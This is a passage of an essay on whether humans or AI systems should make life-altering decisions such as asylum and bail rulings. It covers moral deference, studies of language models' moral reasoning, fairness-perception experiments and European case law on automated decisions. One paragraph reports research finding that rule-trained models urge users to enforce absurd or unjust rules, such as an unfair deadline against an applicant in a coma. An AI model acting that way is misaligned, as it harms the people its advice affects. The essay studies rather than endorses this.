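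This duty applies mainly to refusals, since people who are granted refuge rarely demand a justification. The official could therefore follow the adviser whenever its verdict is that refusal would be wrong. When its verdict is that refusal would be permissible and she disagrees, she could reread the file and refuse only if she finds the reason it is permissible. This would use Hills's fifth ability, finding the right explanation for a conclusion one already knows.

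With the earlier figures, this policy would save all 60 people whom she would have wrongly refused. Suppose she also finds the reason in 30 of the 40 cases where she would have wrongly granted asylum. Her errors would fall from 100 to 10, and she could explain every refusal. Complete deference would prevent the last ten errors too, but she would have to refuse those ten people without being able to explain why. Granting them asylum they aren't entitled to seems better than that. Such errors would be harder to accept in a bail hearing, where a mistaken release could lead to an attack on someone who also has rights.

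The policy has a weakness even in asylum cases. An official who already knows the verdict may settle on the wrong reason and sincerely believe it. The man would then spend his appeal arguing against a reason that had nothing to do with why the refusal was permissible. An adviser that gave its true reasons would be much more useful than one that gave only verdicts, even if it made a few more mistakes.

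### How to recognise a reliable adviser

It is hard to see how the official could know, as she is supposed to, that the adviser is always right. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that nobody has such independent access to moral facts, so we can test a supposed moral expert only by doing our own moral reasoning.

Sliwa replies that this would equally be a reason to distrust ourselves, since we can't independently check our own moral judgment either. We also rely on our own senses to decide whether a witness has good eyesight. Sliwa thinks we need only grounds for believing that an adviser is reliable on the question at hand. The adviser may have judged well before, been recommended by someone trustworthy, or given sensible answers to related questions.

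These are reasonable tests, but somebody has to recognise that the earlier judgments were good and the answers sensible, which takes moral understanding. Sliwa compares people with very poor moral judgment to a man with severe colour blindness, who can safely trust almost anyone about colours. An agency that wants an adviser to overrule its experienced officials can't rely on this comparison, because the agency has to distinguish good judgment from better judgment.

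*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes the general suspicion of moral deference to a suspicion of deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to know the answer than oneself. If that is right, deferring to an adviser whose judgment is clearly superior is not suspect, and the case for doing so depends largely on how clearly anyone can show that superiority.

The agency might not need every official to have moral understanding. *Moral testimony* (2024) defends deference as a division of intellectual labour, and the agency could have a few experts test the adviser while everyone else followed it. This might be enough for accuracy, but no official could explain to the man why he was refused unless one of the experts also dealt with his case.

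### Could a machine make moral judgments?

So far the adviser could be anything that produces correct verdicts. If it also had moral understanding, it could explain the refusal itself. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons that machines cannot make moral judgments. The philosopher John Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots?*, sets out their argument like this:

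1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment, or reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
3. Therefore, machines cannot exercise moral judgment.

The second premise draws on John McDowell, who thought that applying any code of conduct mechanically, however subtle the code, would seem wrong in some cases. The rule about second passports, for example, needs an exception for countries that would hand the applicant back and another for countries that would accept him but not his children. It is hard to believe that the list of exceptions would ever be complete.

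Purves and colleagues don't settle on one account of what moral judgment requires instead of rules. Susienka quotes their list of candidates, which includes moral imagination, the ability to perceive facts as moral considerations, moral experiences with a particular felt character, and wide reflective equilibrium, which roughly means adjusting one's principles and one's judgments about cases until they fit together. Purves and colleagues think no machine could have any of these, even in principle.

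Danaher mainly objects to the first premise. Programmers can train a machine on a large set of examples instead of giving it a list of moral principles. They might also one day copy the workings of a human brain. Danaher adds that claims about what AI can never do tend to turn out false.

Language models have since made this objection much stronger. Developers give them written principles, but nobody wrote a rule from which a model could derive its answer about the man with two passports. A model still runs on precise instructions, but they describe arithmetic, not morality.

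In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar draws the opposite conclusion from the failure of rules. AI agents will face too many situations for anyone to write a rule for each, and any set of instructions will be incomplete and ambiguous. He concludes that developers need to build systems that can recognise and respond to reasons themselves. If McDowell is right about rules, that is a reason to teach machines moral judgment, provided they can learn it.

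Learning from examples may still work less well for morality than for facts. Queloz, in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, notes that models can fill gaps in their training data because truths about the world generally fit together. A model that knows where a river starts and which way it flows can infer a lot about the towns along it. Queloz doubts that truths about values are as systematic. For example, someone who knows that loyalty and fairness both matter can't infer from that which matters more when a witness has to choose between them. But people face this difficulty too, since they have to learn morality from the same untidy material.

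Susienka objects that a system trained on data about other people gives the applicant a report about people who resemble him, when he deserves a judgment about his own case. This is a good objection to a risk score based on his postcode, but a weaker one to a model that reads his whole file and discusses what is unusual about it, even though the model learned to do so from other people's words.

Purves and colleagues also considered whether a machine without moral judgment might still do better than a person. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a weapon with no moral judgment that picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Similarly, an asylum official with excellent moral judgment can still be wrong about whether the second country would admit the man, or send the decision after he has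 been deported.

They reply that people who fight must act for the right reasons, which a machine cannot do. But they accept that a large enough moral improvement could outweigh this objection to using such machines, even though it is a strong one. Their argument therefore supports the claim that machines lack something humans can have, but it doesn't show how many errors we should accept to keep it.

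### Testing models' moral reasoning

Experiments can measure several abilities like those on Hills's list. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) gave 12 moral scenarios from earlier research to six language models and collected answers from 22 people who were not philosophers. Both groups had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach an overall judgment and say what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers.

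The table shows how many models did significantly better than the humans on each task. The percentages, derived from the paper's statistical estimates, are the share of comparisons the best model would win against the human answers, so 50% would be a tie.

| Task | Models significantly better than humans | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | 4 of 6 | GPT-4o, 58% |
| Weighing the features | 3 of 6 | GPT-4o, 57% |
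| Saying why they matter | 1 of 6 | GPT-4o, 54% |
| Reaching a clear judgment | 1 of 6 | Llama 3.3, 55% |
| Identifying missing information | 4 of 6 | DeepSeek V3, 55% |

No model did significantly worse than the humans on any task. The margins were small, but the human answers were better than typical because the researchers picked the best of the four to six they received for each scenario. The raters agreed only moderately about which answer was better. On average, 72% of them sided with the majority, compared with about 61% if everyone had chosen at random. The models may also have seen the published scenarios during training.

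Kilov and colleagues thought these scenarios were too easy in another respect, because most of the irrelevant details had already been removed. So they wrote 12 new scenarios that mixed important facts with unimportant ones. This time, several models were significantly worse than humans at identifying what mattered. An asylum file is much more like the new scenarios, since the fact that decides the case might be one line in a long interview about the applicant's journey. A model that misses that line can make the wrong decision and still explain it very well.

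All six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old. Lazar, one of the researchers, now thinks models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and recommends judging them by the best ones with their reasoning features switched on. The second experiment is therefore more useful for deciding what an agency should test for than for judging what today's models can do.

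An agency would also need to test more than verdicts. Kilov and colleagues compare a model that predicts people's moral judgments to a system that predicts people's answers to mathematics questions. The mathematics system would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger, and might score very well without understanding any mathematics. They also cite earlier research in which models did better than humans on a set of ethics questions but changed their verdicts when a question was reworded without changing its moral content. Those models failed to show Hills's fourth ability, because someone who grasps the reason should see that it still applies after the rewording.

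Lazar points out that recognising reasons and acting on them are different skills. Someone can know what is right and not do it, or do it without being able to explain why. Lazar's research group argues that training models to obey rules has made them too inclined to urge users to obey rules, even absurd or unjust ones. Such a model might explain well why a deadline was unfair to an applicant in a coma and then advise the official to enforce it, even though equity would require an exception.

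### Performing the abilities and caring about the stakes

Hills's six abilities are all things one does, so a machine could perform them without feeling anything. KU News' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* describes one version of this view. According to the study, AI lacks practical judgment, but the transformer design behind language models works as an equivalent and lets them form principles of action that take account of morally important facts.

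Other philosophers think understanding requires more than this. Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that Hills's account is too narrow because it can't explain why personal experience matters. An official who once had to leave her own home in a hurry may recognise something in the man's story that an explanation could not have taught her. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgments as the point "where thought becomes practical", which suggests that classifying an act as wrong may not be enough.

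Some philosophers who have written about autonomous weapons make similar claims about feeling. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) find it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that seem indispensable when people make moral decisions. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life. Susienka thinks machines cannot feel the weight of a life-changing decision, because they are not conscious of themselves and don't share our vulnerability.

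On Enoch's account, moral deference feels wrong because we expect moral emotions to be about the particular things that are good or bad. An official who sees for herself why a refusal would be wrong can be moved by the man's danger. One who relies on the adviser may be moved only by the wish to do whatever is right, which is a decent motive but has little to do with him. If concern for the man himself is what matters, having a human sign the adviser's verdicts would not supply it. Susienka also thinks an official who only reports a machine's conclusion has not taken responsibility for it.

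How much moral understanding the case for human judges requires depends on what that understanding is for. If its purpose is to handle new cases and give the person being judged an explanation they can challenge, it is enough that the judge can do those things. Whether machines can do them too is an empirical question, and a human judge's advantage may not last. If the purpose is to act for the right reasons, those reasons must also have produced the decision. Even this might not require feeling, since Kant's shopkeeper needs a sense of duty to be honest for the right reason, but no affection for his customers.

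Only the claim that the man should face someone who cares what happens to him would exclude every machine without feelings, however well it reasoned. This claim is close to the demand for recognition respect. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support something like it by comparing an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier, who may obey the rules of war but is unmoved by killing. Most of us would be uneasy if an army recruited such people as a matter of policy, but surely this is partly because we expect them to do something terrible sooner or later. It is less clear what we should think of such a soldier if we knew he would never do anything terrible.

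Caring can also make decisions worse. In the war-crimes experiment, the judges were more lenient towards the remorseful defendant on a question to which remorse was irrelevant. A rule that only humans may decide would guarantee the man an official who is able to care about him, but she may feel very little if she has read hundreds of similar stories. If she refuses him by mistake, he will still be deported, so it is hard to see why she should be free to ignore an adviser that would have told her to let him stay.

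## Experiments on being judged by a machine

In studies involving thousands of people, participants on average rated it less fair for a machine to judge someone than for a human to do so. These ratings can't settle whether the preference for a human is justified, but they give some clues about the reasons for it.

### The robot court

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments with American adults. In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 participants each read one of three stories in which a 25-year-old named John Smith lost his case. In one, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another, he was his family's only earner and asked for bail after police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he had waved a gun at a bank teller, who died of a heart attack, and he received the maximum sentence for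 manslaughter.

The researchers randomly varied three features of the story. Either a human or an algorithm decided, and the story described both as highly competent. John either had a hearing or didn't. In hearings where the algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Finally, the reasoning was either easy to follow, like a flowchart that anyone could rerun with different facts, or too complex to describe in simple terms. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

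Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human on average. In the second experiment, in March 2021, 5,086 new participants read only the bail story, and the gap was 0.58 points. The averages below are calculated from its published estimates.

| Bail story | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Decision hard to understand | 4.60 | 4.06 |
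| Decision easy to understand | 4.94 | 4.32 |

Across both kinds of decision-maker, a hearing raised the ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.30. Together these nearly equal the gap, and Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between an algorithm that offered both and a human who offered neither. They call this "algorithmic offsetting", but it compares a machine's best procedure with a human's worst. When both gave John a hearing, the human still rated 0.65 points higher.

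The comparison is still relevant because human courts don't always offer a hearing. US immigration judges can now refuse some asylum claims without a full hearing, and a machine might be able to hear every applicant cheaply. But a hearing may be worth less before a machine. In both experiments, a hearing raised the human's ratings more than the algorithm's, by 0.34 points in the first and 0.13 in the second, though neither difference was statistically significant.

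Giving reasons also seems to make people see public decisions as fairer. Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach found this in 2026, according to a publication list from Erasmus University Rotterdam.

### Why the algorithm scored lower

Participants in the robot-court experiments also estimated how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, how well it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case. Chen and colleagues used these answers to estimate how much each belief contributed to the gap in the second experiment. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12%, and being able to make one's case for only 2%.

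This supports the better-decision argument. If people distrust the algorithm mainly because they expect it to make worse decisions, evidence that it makes better ones could change their minds. But the estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both people's beliefs about the decision-maker and their fairness ratings. Someone who dislikes algorithms may rate them low on everything, which would make doubts about accuracy appear to explain the low fairness rating. Even if the four shares can be added together, about 29% of the gap remains unexplained.

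If people are responding to the seriousness of judging someone, the gap should grow with the stakes. The estimated gap was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence. That order fits, but the differences could easily be due to chance. It is surprising that people minded a robot arbitrator for a smudged lens nearly as much as a robot judge for bail.

### A better machine and less control

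*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) came closer to testing a machine that does better than people. Its 1,198 British participants read descriptions of how the state handles tax returns, welfare claims and bail. In one version of the bail story, judges decided alone, and bias, fatigue and differing views of the criteria made their decisions inconsistent. In another, an AI system first gave each defendant a risk score, which made decisions more consistent and shortened defendants' time in jail before trial.

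Three other versions described the same benefits, but each added a different problem: judges relied on the scores so heavily that they were losing the ability to question them, defendants could hardly challenge a score, or nobody outside the company knew how the system worked. Participants rated from 1 to 7 their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control over its decisions.

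| How the state decides bail | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 3.26 | 4.21 |
| AI scores, with benefits | 3.64 | 4.64 |
| Benefits, but judges over-rely on AI | 2.69 | 5.41 |
| Benefits, but scores are hard to contest | 2.85 | 5.22 |
| Benefits, but nobody can inspect the system | 2.75 | 5.37 |

In the second row, people trusted the machine more but felt they had less control with it. This is some evidence that they care about more than results, since they had been told in the story that the machine's results were better.

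The fall in trust when scores were hard to contest is weaker evidence for human judges. In the story, courts presumed the system was right, defendants had to prove otherwise, and appeals took too long to help anyone awaiting trial. Wuttke and colleagues didn't include a version in which human judges were equally hard to challenge, and people might have disliked that just as much. The result supports a right of appeal, which a state could also provide for a machine's decisions.

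### Adding a human reviewer

In newer experiments, people largely accepted algorithms when a human was also involved in the decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration. When a human judge consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision, the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges disappeared, even if the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that people viewed hybrid decisions much like human ones, but rated AI judges as less fair in their procedure and in how they treated people.

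A human reviewer closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that the gap was also smaller among Black participants than White ones. These differences may be because people who trust human judges less see less harm in replacing those judges with a machine, and less benefit in having a human check it.

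### Is the preference a prejudice?

Some of this distrust of algorithms may be unwarranted. The robot-court stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent, and participants still thought the algorithm less accurate. But a reasonable person might discount such an assurance, since officials also vouched for Robodebt, and a Michigan claimant who trusted MiDAS would have been mistaken.

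Acting on the preference for human decisions can do harm. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding dangerous water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and returned the decisions to people, who found far fewer of the pipes. Whether a person or a machine picks the next pipe to dig up doesn't affect anyone's dignity, so it is hard to see how residents benefited from the change.

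The reviewer experiments make it harder to say that people are responding to something valuable. If they wanted somebody to think carefully about John, a cursory review should have reassured them much less than a thorough one. They might instead have wanted a person with the final say who could be called on to defend the ruling. That isn't obviously a prejudice, but the studies can't establish whether this was their reason.

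All these participants were also reading a story, usually about somebody else. Wuttke and colleagues point out that few people have direct experience of government services that use AI, and they call for studies of those who do. Dhami's offenders had been through the courts themselves, and they preferred a human judge even though they expected a human to make more errors. But Dhami was reporting what people she worked with had told her, and a person may prefer a human judge because he hopes to persuade the judge to give him a lighter sentence.

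### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka gives a reason to prefer a human judge that doesn't depend on how many people share the preference. A judge has duties to the particular defendant in her courtroom, much as a doctor has duties to a patient, and Susienka asks what happens to these duties when a machine decides.

1. Everyone deserves recognition respect, which Susienka takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall (1977), simply because they are human moral agents.
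2. When a decision will alter someone's life, this respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight. That person must appreciate what the decision means for this particular life, endorse it as their own judgment and take responsibility for it.
3. Only a moral agent can do that. A machine can pursue goals and respond to its surroundings, but it isn't conscious of itself, has no emotions and doesn't share our vulnerability.
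4. Leaving a life-altering decision to a machine therefore denies the person respect that they deserve.
5. Nothing in this argument assumes that the machine made a mistake, so the person has a complaint even if the decision was correct.

The last step separates Susienka's complaint from the worry about responsibility gaps, because the complaint applies even when nothing has gone wrong. Susienka rejects the objection that a court would at least treat defendants as equals if it sent them all to the same unbiased machine, on the grounds that it would treat them all the same without recognising any of them.

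Much depends on step 2. A doctor can rely entirely on a laboratory for a diagnosis and still take seriously the fact that she is telling a man he will die. A judge could perhaps do the same with a machine's ruling. Susienka thinks the judge must endorse the conclusion, not just pass it on. But the judge could do that by studying the machine's reasons until she agreed with them. Recognition respect would then require a human to endorse the ruling, but not to be the first to work it out.

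A harder problem is that taking someone's life seriously surely includes wanting to decide their case correctly. If, as before, the human court leaves 70 wrong rulings in every 1,000 and the machine leaves 50, a judge who fully understood what deportation would mean for the asylum seeker might particularly want the machine's answer. If she ignored it so that she could take responsibility for the decision herself, and got the case wrong, the applicant could fairly ask whether she had been protecting her own dignity rather than theirs.

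Susienka allows that we might decide, all things considered, that a machine is the best option in some cases, provided we are honest about what we lose. People who have suffered biased treatment may also prefer an AI judge, and Susienka wouldn't stop them from having one. This suggests that a human decision is something a person can claim or give up. If so, the state could offer the asylum seeker a choice between a human and a machine, as long as it told her the error rates and gave her the same right of appeal either way.

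The argument also concerns those who hand over the decision. Susienka worries that relying on machines will make people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society, a loss that the philosopher John Dewey believed weakens democracy. The British experiment gives this worry some support, since people felt less in control even when the machine improved the service. But few citizens ever decide a bail case, and people can feel powerless before judges too.

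### Standing in the defendant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want judges to be people who could also stand trial. Such a judge can look at a defendant and think "there but for the grace of God". In a democracy, this makes judgment a form of self-rule, because the people who judge live under the same law and the same courts. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of drunk driving on thin evidence also has to live in a town where juries convict on such evidence.

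In their later article, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that being able to swap places makes mercy easier. They think a humane legal system needs mercy and that no machine could provide it, even in principle. A machine could shorten sentences for dying prisoners, so their claim must be that this would not count as mercy unless the judge could have been in the prisoner's position. Huq doubts that mercy can support a right to a human judge, because nobody is entitled to mercy. A defender could answer that a person with no right to mercy might still have a right to a judge who can show it.

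Role reversal works less well outside the jury room. An American immigration judge is very unlikely to seek asylum in the United States, and a wealthy judge may find it hard to imagine being jailed because he could not pay bail. The possibility of trading places also matters little if the judge never thinks about it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi suggests that role reversal may also have substitutes. For example, if one of its purposes is to discourage harsh judgments, a legislature could limit the penalties a machine may impose.

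Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say, half in jest, that the law will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. That would meet the formal requirement, since the judge could also be put on trial. But it would be little comfort to a human defendant, because a robot judge could lose its liberty, if it had any, but not its childhood friends or the last years of its parents' lives. The important condition seems to be that judge and defendant can lose the same kinds of things, which brings the idea close to Susienka's shared vulnerability.

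### When the human humiliates

Huq objects that defenders of human judges assume, rather than show, that a human respects people more than a machine does. In courts and offices that process large numbers of people, an official may form an opinion of someone within minutes. Huq adds that the official may dislike the person, perhaps out of prejudice, and that others may be watching. A machine might do less harm to the person's dignity because it never shows contempt.

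This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that having a human judge is enough. An applicant whose judge sighs through her account of being tortured hasn't received recognition respect. She may even have suffered something worse than a machine's failure to recognise her, because the judge understood that a person was speaking and still treated her story as a nuisance.

Susienka can agree, because the argument sets a standard for human judges and doesn't claim that they all meet it. The sighing judge fails that standard, as the machine does. But a state has to choose from the judges and machines available to it. If most hearings are rushed, the choice may be between a human hearing, with a small chance of real recognition and some risk of contempt, and a polite machine procedure with no chance of either. Someone could reasonably choose the machine, especially if they have been treated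 with contempt before. Smaller caseloads would improve the odds at human hearings, but they cost money.

Huq also doubts that human courts are easier to understand than algorithms, because criminal procedure may be just as baffling to a defendant with no legal training. That is a fair point, but a decent lawyer can explain the procedure to the defendant.

### Must recognition be felt?

Susienka thinks a person making a life-changing decision should feel something about it. If recognition is partly a feeling, a machine without feelings can't provide it, and neither can a judge who has gone numb after 20 years of hearing terrible stories. The applicant also can't check what her judge feels.

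An applicant can see whether a judge lets her finish, asks about the part of her story that matters most, answers her arguments and says plainly what a refusal will mean for her. A machine can do all of these things, and people respond to such behaviour even when they know it comes from a machine. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people rated a computer more kindly when the computer itself asked for the rating than when a person did. So a machine could probably give many applicants the impression of recognition.

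An impression isn't always enough. If a friend apologises and you later learn that he was reading from a script and didn't mean it, you have lost something, even though he said all the right words. But the friend may have lacked commitment rather than emotion. A judge who feels numb but rereads the file because somebody's life depends on it shows more respect than one who weeps and then skims it.

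On this reading, recognizing a person means letting their importance govern how you treat them, whatever you feel. This is the most defensible version of Susienka's view, because tired judges can live up to it. It also makes the case against machines less certain, because that case now depends on whether a machine can be committed to anything, which Tasioulas denies. Susienka adds that even if a machine could take on our duties, we would still have to ask whether to hand them to something that isn't part of our relationships with one another.

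### Will people get used to it?

Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker may fade, and that what strikes us as dehumanising will seem ordinary to our children. In that case the wish might be little more than an "aesthetic preference" about how we deal with the state. The robot-court experiments predate ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a machine that could answer their arguments, so attitudes may already have changed.

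Few people now feel slighted when a cash machine rather than a bank clerk hands them their money, and it would be odd to say they have forgotten what they deserve. But people also get used to bad treatment. In a courthouse where every hearing lasts four minutes, defendants may stop expecting anyone to listen, which would not make the hearings fair.

A change in attitudes would not show whether the old preference for human judges was justified, and the reason for the change would matter more. Seeing AI judges correct many wrongful refusals would be a good reason to accept them. Susienka worries about a worse reason, that people have come to trust one another so little. Susienka suggests that this may partly explain why more than half of Europeans in a 2021 poll supported replacing some legislators with AI.

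### People who merely sign off

Susienka doubts that having a human approve the machine's recommendations protects anyone's dignity. Reviewers face pressure to agree with the machine, and frequently overruling it would waste the time it was supposed to save. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned in 2019 that such reviewers may become "largely totemic humans" who are there to absorb the blame. Judges may not be much better placed than other reviewers. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, concludes that judges who use high-risk decision-support systems face too big a task if they have to oversee them alone.

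A token reviewer satisfied most participants in the experiments, which makes this more worrying. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A government that wanted to save money could have an official sign each ruling and win back most of the public's approval. The asylum seeker would get neither a careful human judgment nor a public debate about whether a machine should decide her case.

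A reviewer can be responsible for a decision only if she has time to read the file and is free to disagree with the machine. Even then, after agreeing with it 500 times in a row, she may find it hard to consider the next case with an open mind. One test would be to include some deliberately wrong recommendations in her work and count how many she catches, provided that somebody corrects the ones she misses before they affect anyone.

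### Legitimacy and justice

A court can be legitimate in the sense that people accept its authority or in the sense that they ought to, and fairness ratings are evidence about the first. Chen and colleagues draw on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. If robot judges seemed unfair, some people might be less willing to comply with their rulings. A government should take that harm into account even if it thinks the public is mistaken. However, the experiments didn't measure compliance, and a drop of about half a point on a seven-point fairness scale may change behaviour very little.

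Ratings can't show whether people ought to accept a court. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia acknowledge that people may believe a robot judge is fair when it isn't. A designer could exploit this by giving everyone a long hearing that never changes the result, or a soothing but false explanation. People can also wrongly reject a machine that would have treated them better.

The ratings also don't show how much accuracy people would give up to have a human judge. Each participant in the robot-court experiments rated only one decision-maker, and the stories described the human and the algorithm as equally competent, so nobody had to choose between a human and a more accurate machine. An experiment could measure this by offering people a human court that makes 70 wrong rulings in 1,000 and a machine that makes 50, then changing the numbers until they switched. Researchers could offer the same choice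 to people who have been refused asylum or bail. The answers would show what risks people would accept for themselves, but not whether they would be justified in imposing those risks on an applicant who would rather have the machine.

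## The right to a human decision in European law

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people in the European Union a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal or similarly serious effect on them. They don't have to prove that a human decision is worth having before they demand one. Huq considers Article 22 the most important version of the right so far. A French law of 1978 had already forbidden courts to base a judgment of somebody's conduct on an automated profile of their personality, and a 1995 EU directive had required every member state to limit automated decisions.

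### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 applies when a machine alone makes a decision that changes someone's legal position, such as refusing asylum or stopping a benefit, or that affects them about as much. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online loan application as an example of the second kind. A film recommendation does not affect someone enough to qualify.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has held that these include the same three rights.

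The exception for decisions authorised by law matters most here, because a state that wants to automate its rights decisions can also write the law. A parliament could let a machine rule on asylum claims, and a human would then review a claim only if the applicant objected. In Germany, authorities may fully automate an administrative decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgment, which allows automated tax assessments but hardly asylum rulings. Bail decisions fall outside the GDPR because a separate directive, with a similar rule, covers criminal justice.

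### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had been calculated. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept secret how much weight it gave each factor, and added that lenders make the decisions. The German court that heard the dispute saw that the law would have a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation under these rules, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

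The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The Court reasoned that "decision" is a broad word that can cover calculating a score, that this calculation was automated, and that the score had a serious effect because, according to the German court, lenders refused almost everyone whose score was too low. The Court also held that Article 22 is a ban in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The ban therefore protects people who never object. In Michigan, most of the people whom the MiDAS system wrongly accused did not object.

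American law has moved in a similar direction. Huq cites a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges see an offender's risk score but forbade them to treat it as the deciding factor in whether he could safely stay in the community.

Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, a decision can count as automated even when an official signs it. If software rated each asylum seeker's credibility from 0 to 100, and officials refused nearly everyone who scored below 40, the rating would in effect be the decision.

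But officials who follow the rating in 98% of cases may never open the file, or they may read every file carefully and find that the rating is nearly always right. The more accurate the machine, the more often careful reviewers will agree with it, and the harder they will be to distinguish from officials who merely sign. Courts therefore need evidence of how officials reach their conclusions, as well as how often they agree with the rating.

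### What the person must be told

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know how the organisation reached it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in a dispute over a mobile phone contract. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested she might not pay.

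In February 2025 the Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and understandable to an ordinary person, so a complicated formula or a description of every step of the calculation isn't enough. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's.

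The ruling deals with most of Tasioulas's worries about explanations. It makes explanations available and intelligible, and the words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story that had nothing to do with the result. But it does not require the reasons to be good ones, so the customer might learn that her postcode counted against her and have no right under Article 15 to a better reason.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed after two more years at the same address. As with the rejected borrower, this may not give her grounds to challenge the result, but it can reveal a factual mistake. If the company's records show one year at an address where she has lived for nine, she has a strong reason to demand a new decision.

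### How to tell a decision from a signature

Uber drivers have tested in court what counts as human involvement. Several lost access to the app after Uber's software detected signs of fraud, and they sued in Amsterdam. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków reviewed such cases and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A district court accepted this argument in 2021.

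The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that Uber had failed to show what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and that the drivers had never had a chance to speak to them. It concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The court expected Uber to prove that its reviewers had made a real decision, which is sensible, since a driver can't know what reviewers did in an office in Kraków. The ruling fits guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, which say a reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result.

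A later case was simpler because no human was involved. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. According to PPC Land, this went on from 2018 to 2022. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) says the authority also penalised Uber for not telling drivers about the automated decisions. Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

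The French drivers first complained in 2020. The fine came six years later and goes to the Dutch state, not to the drivers. It may still make other companies more careful. But a company that has no reviewers can appear to comply by hiring some, and it is much harder for an outsider to prove that reviewers aren't thinking about the decisions than to prove that a company has no reviewers.

Hennis, who trains companies in AI compliance, proposes asking whether a reviewer knows why the system flagged a person, has the time and authority to disagree with it, and reaches a different result often enough to show that disagreement is possible. If the machine is right 99 times in 100, the last criterion may lead reviewers to overrule correct decisions to show their independence. Planting deliberately wrong recommendations among the real ones, as suggested earlier, would be a better check, because reviewers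 would do well by disagreeing only when they should.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when other available information contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rate fell from 80% to 20%.

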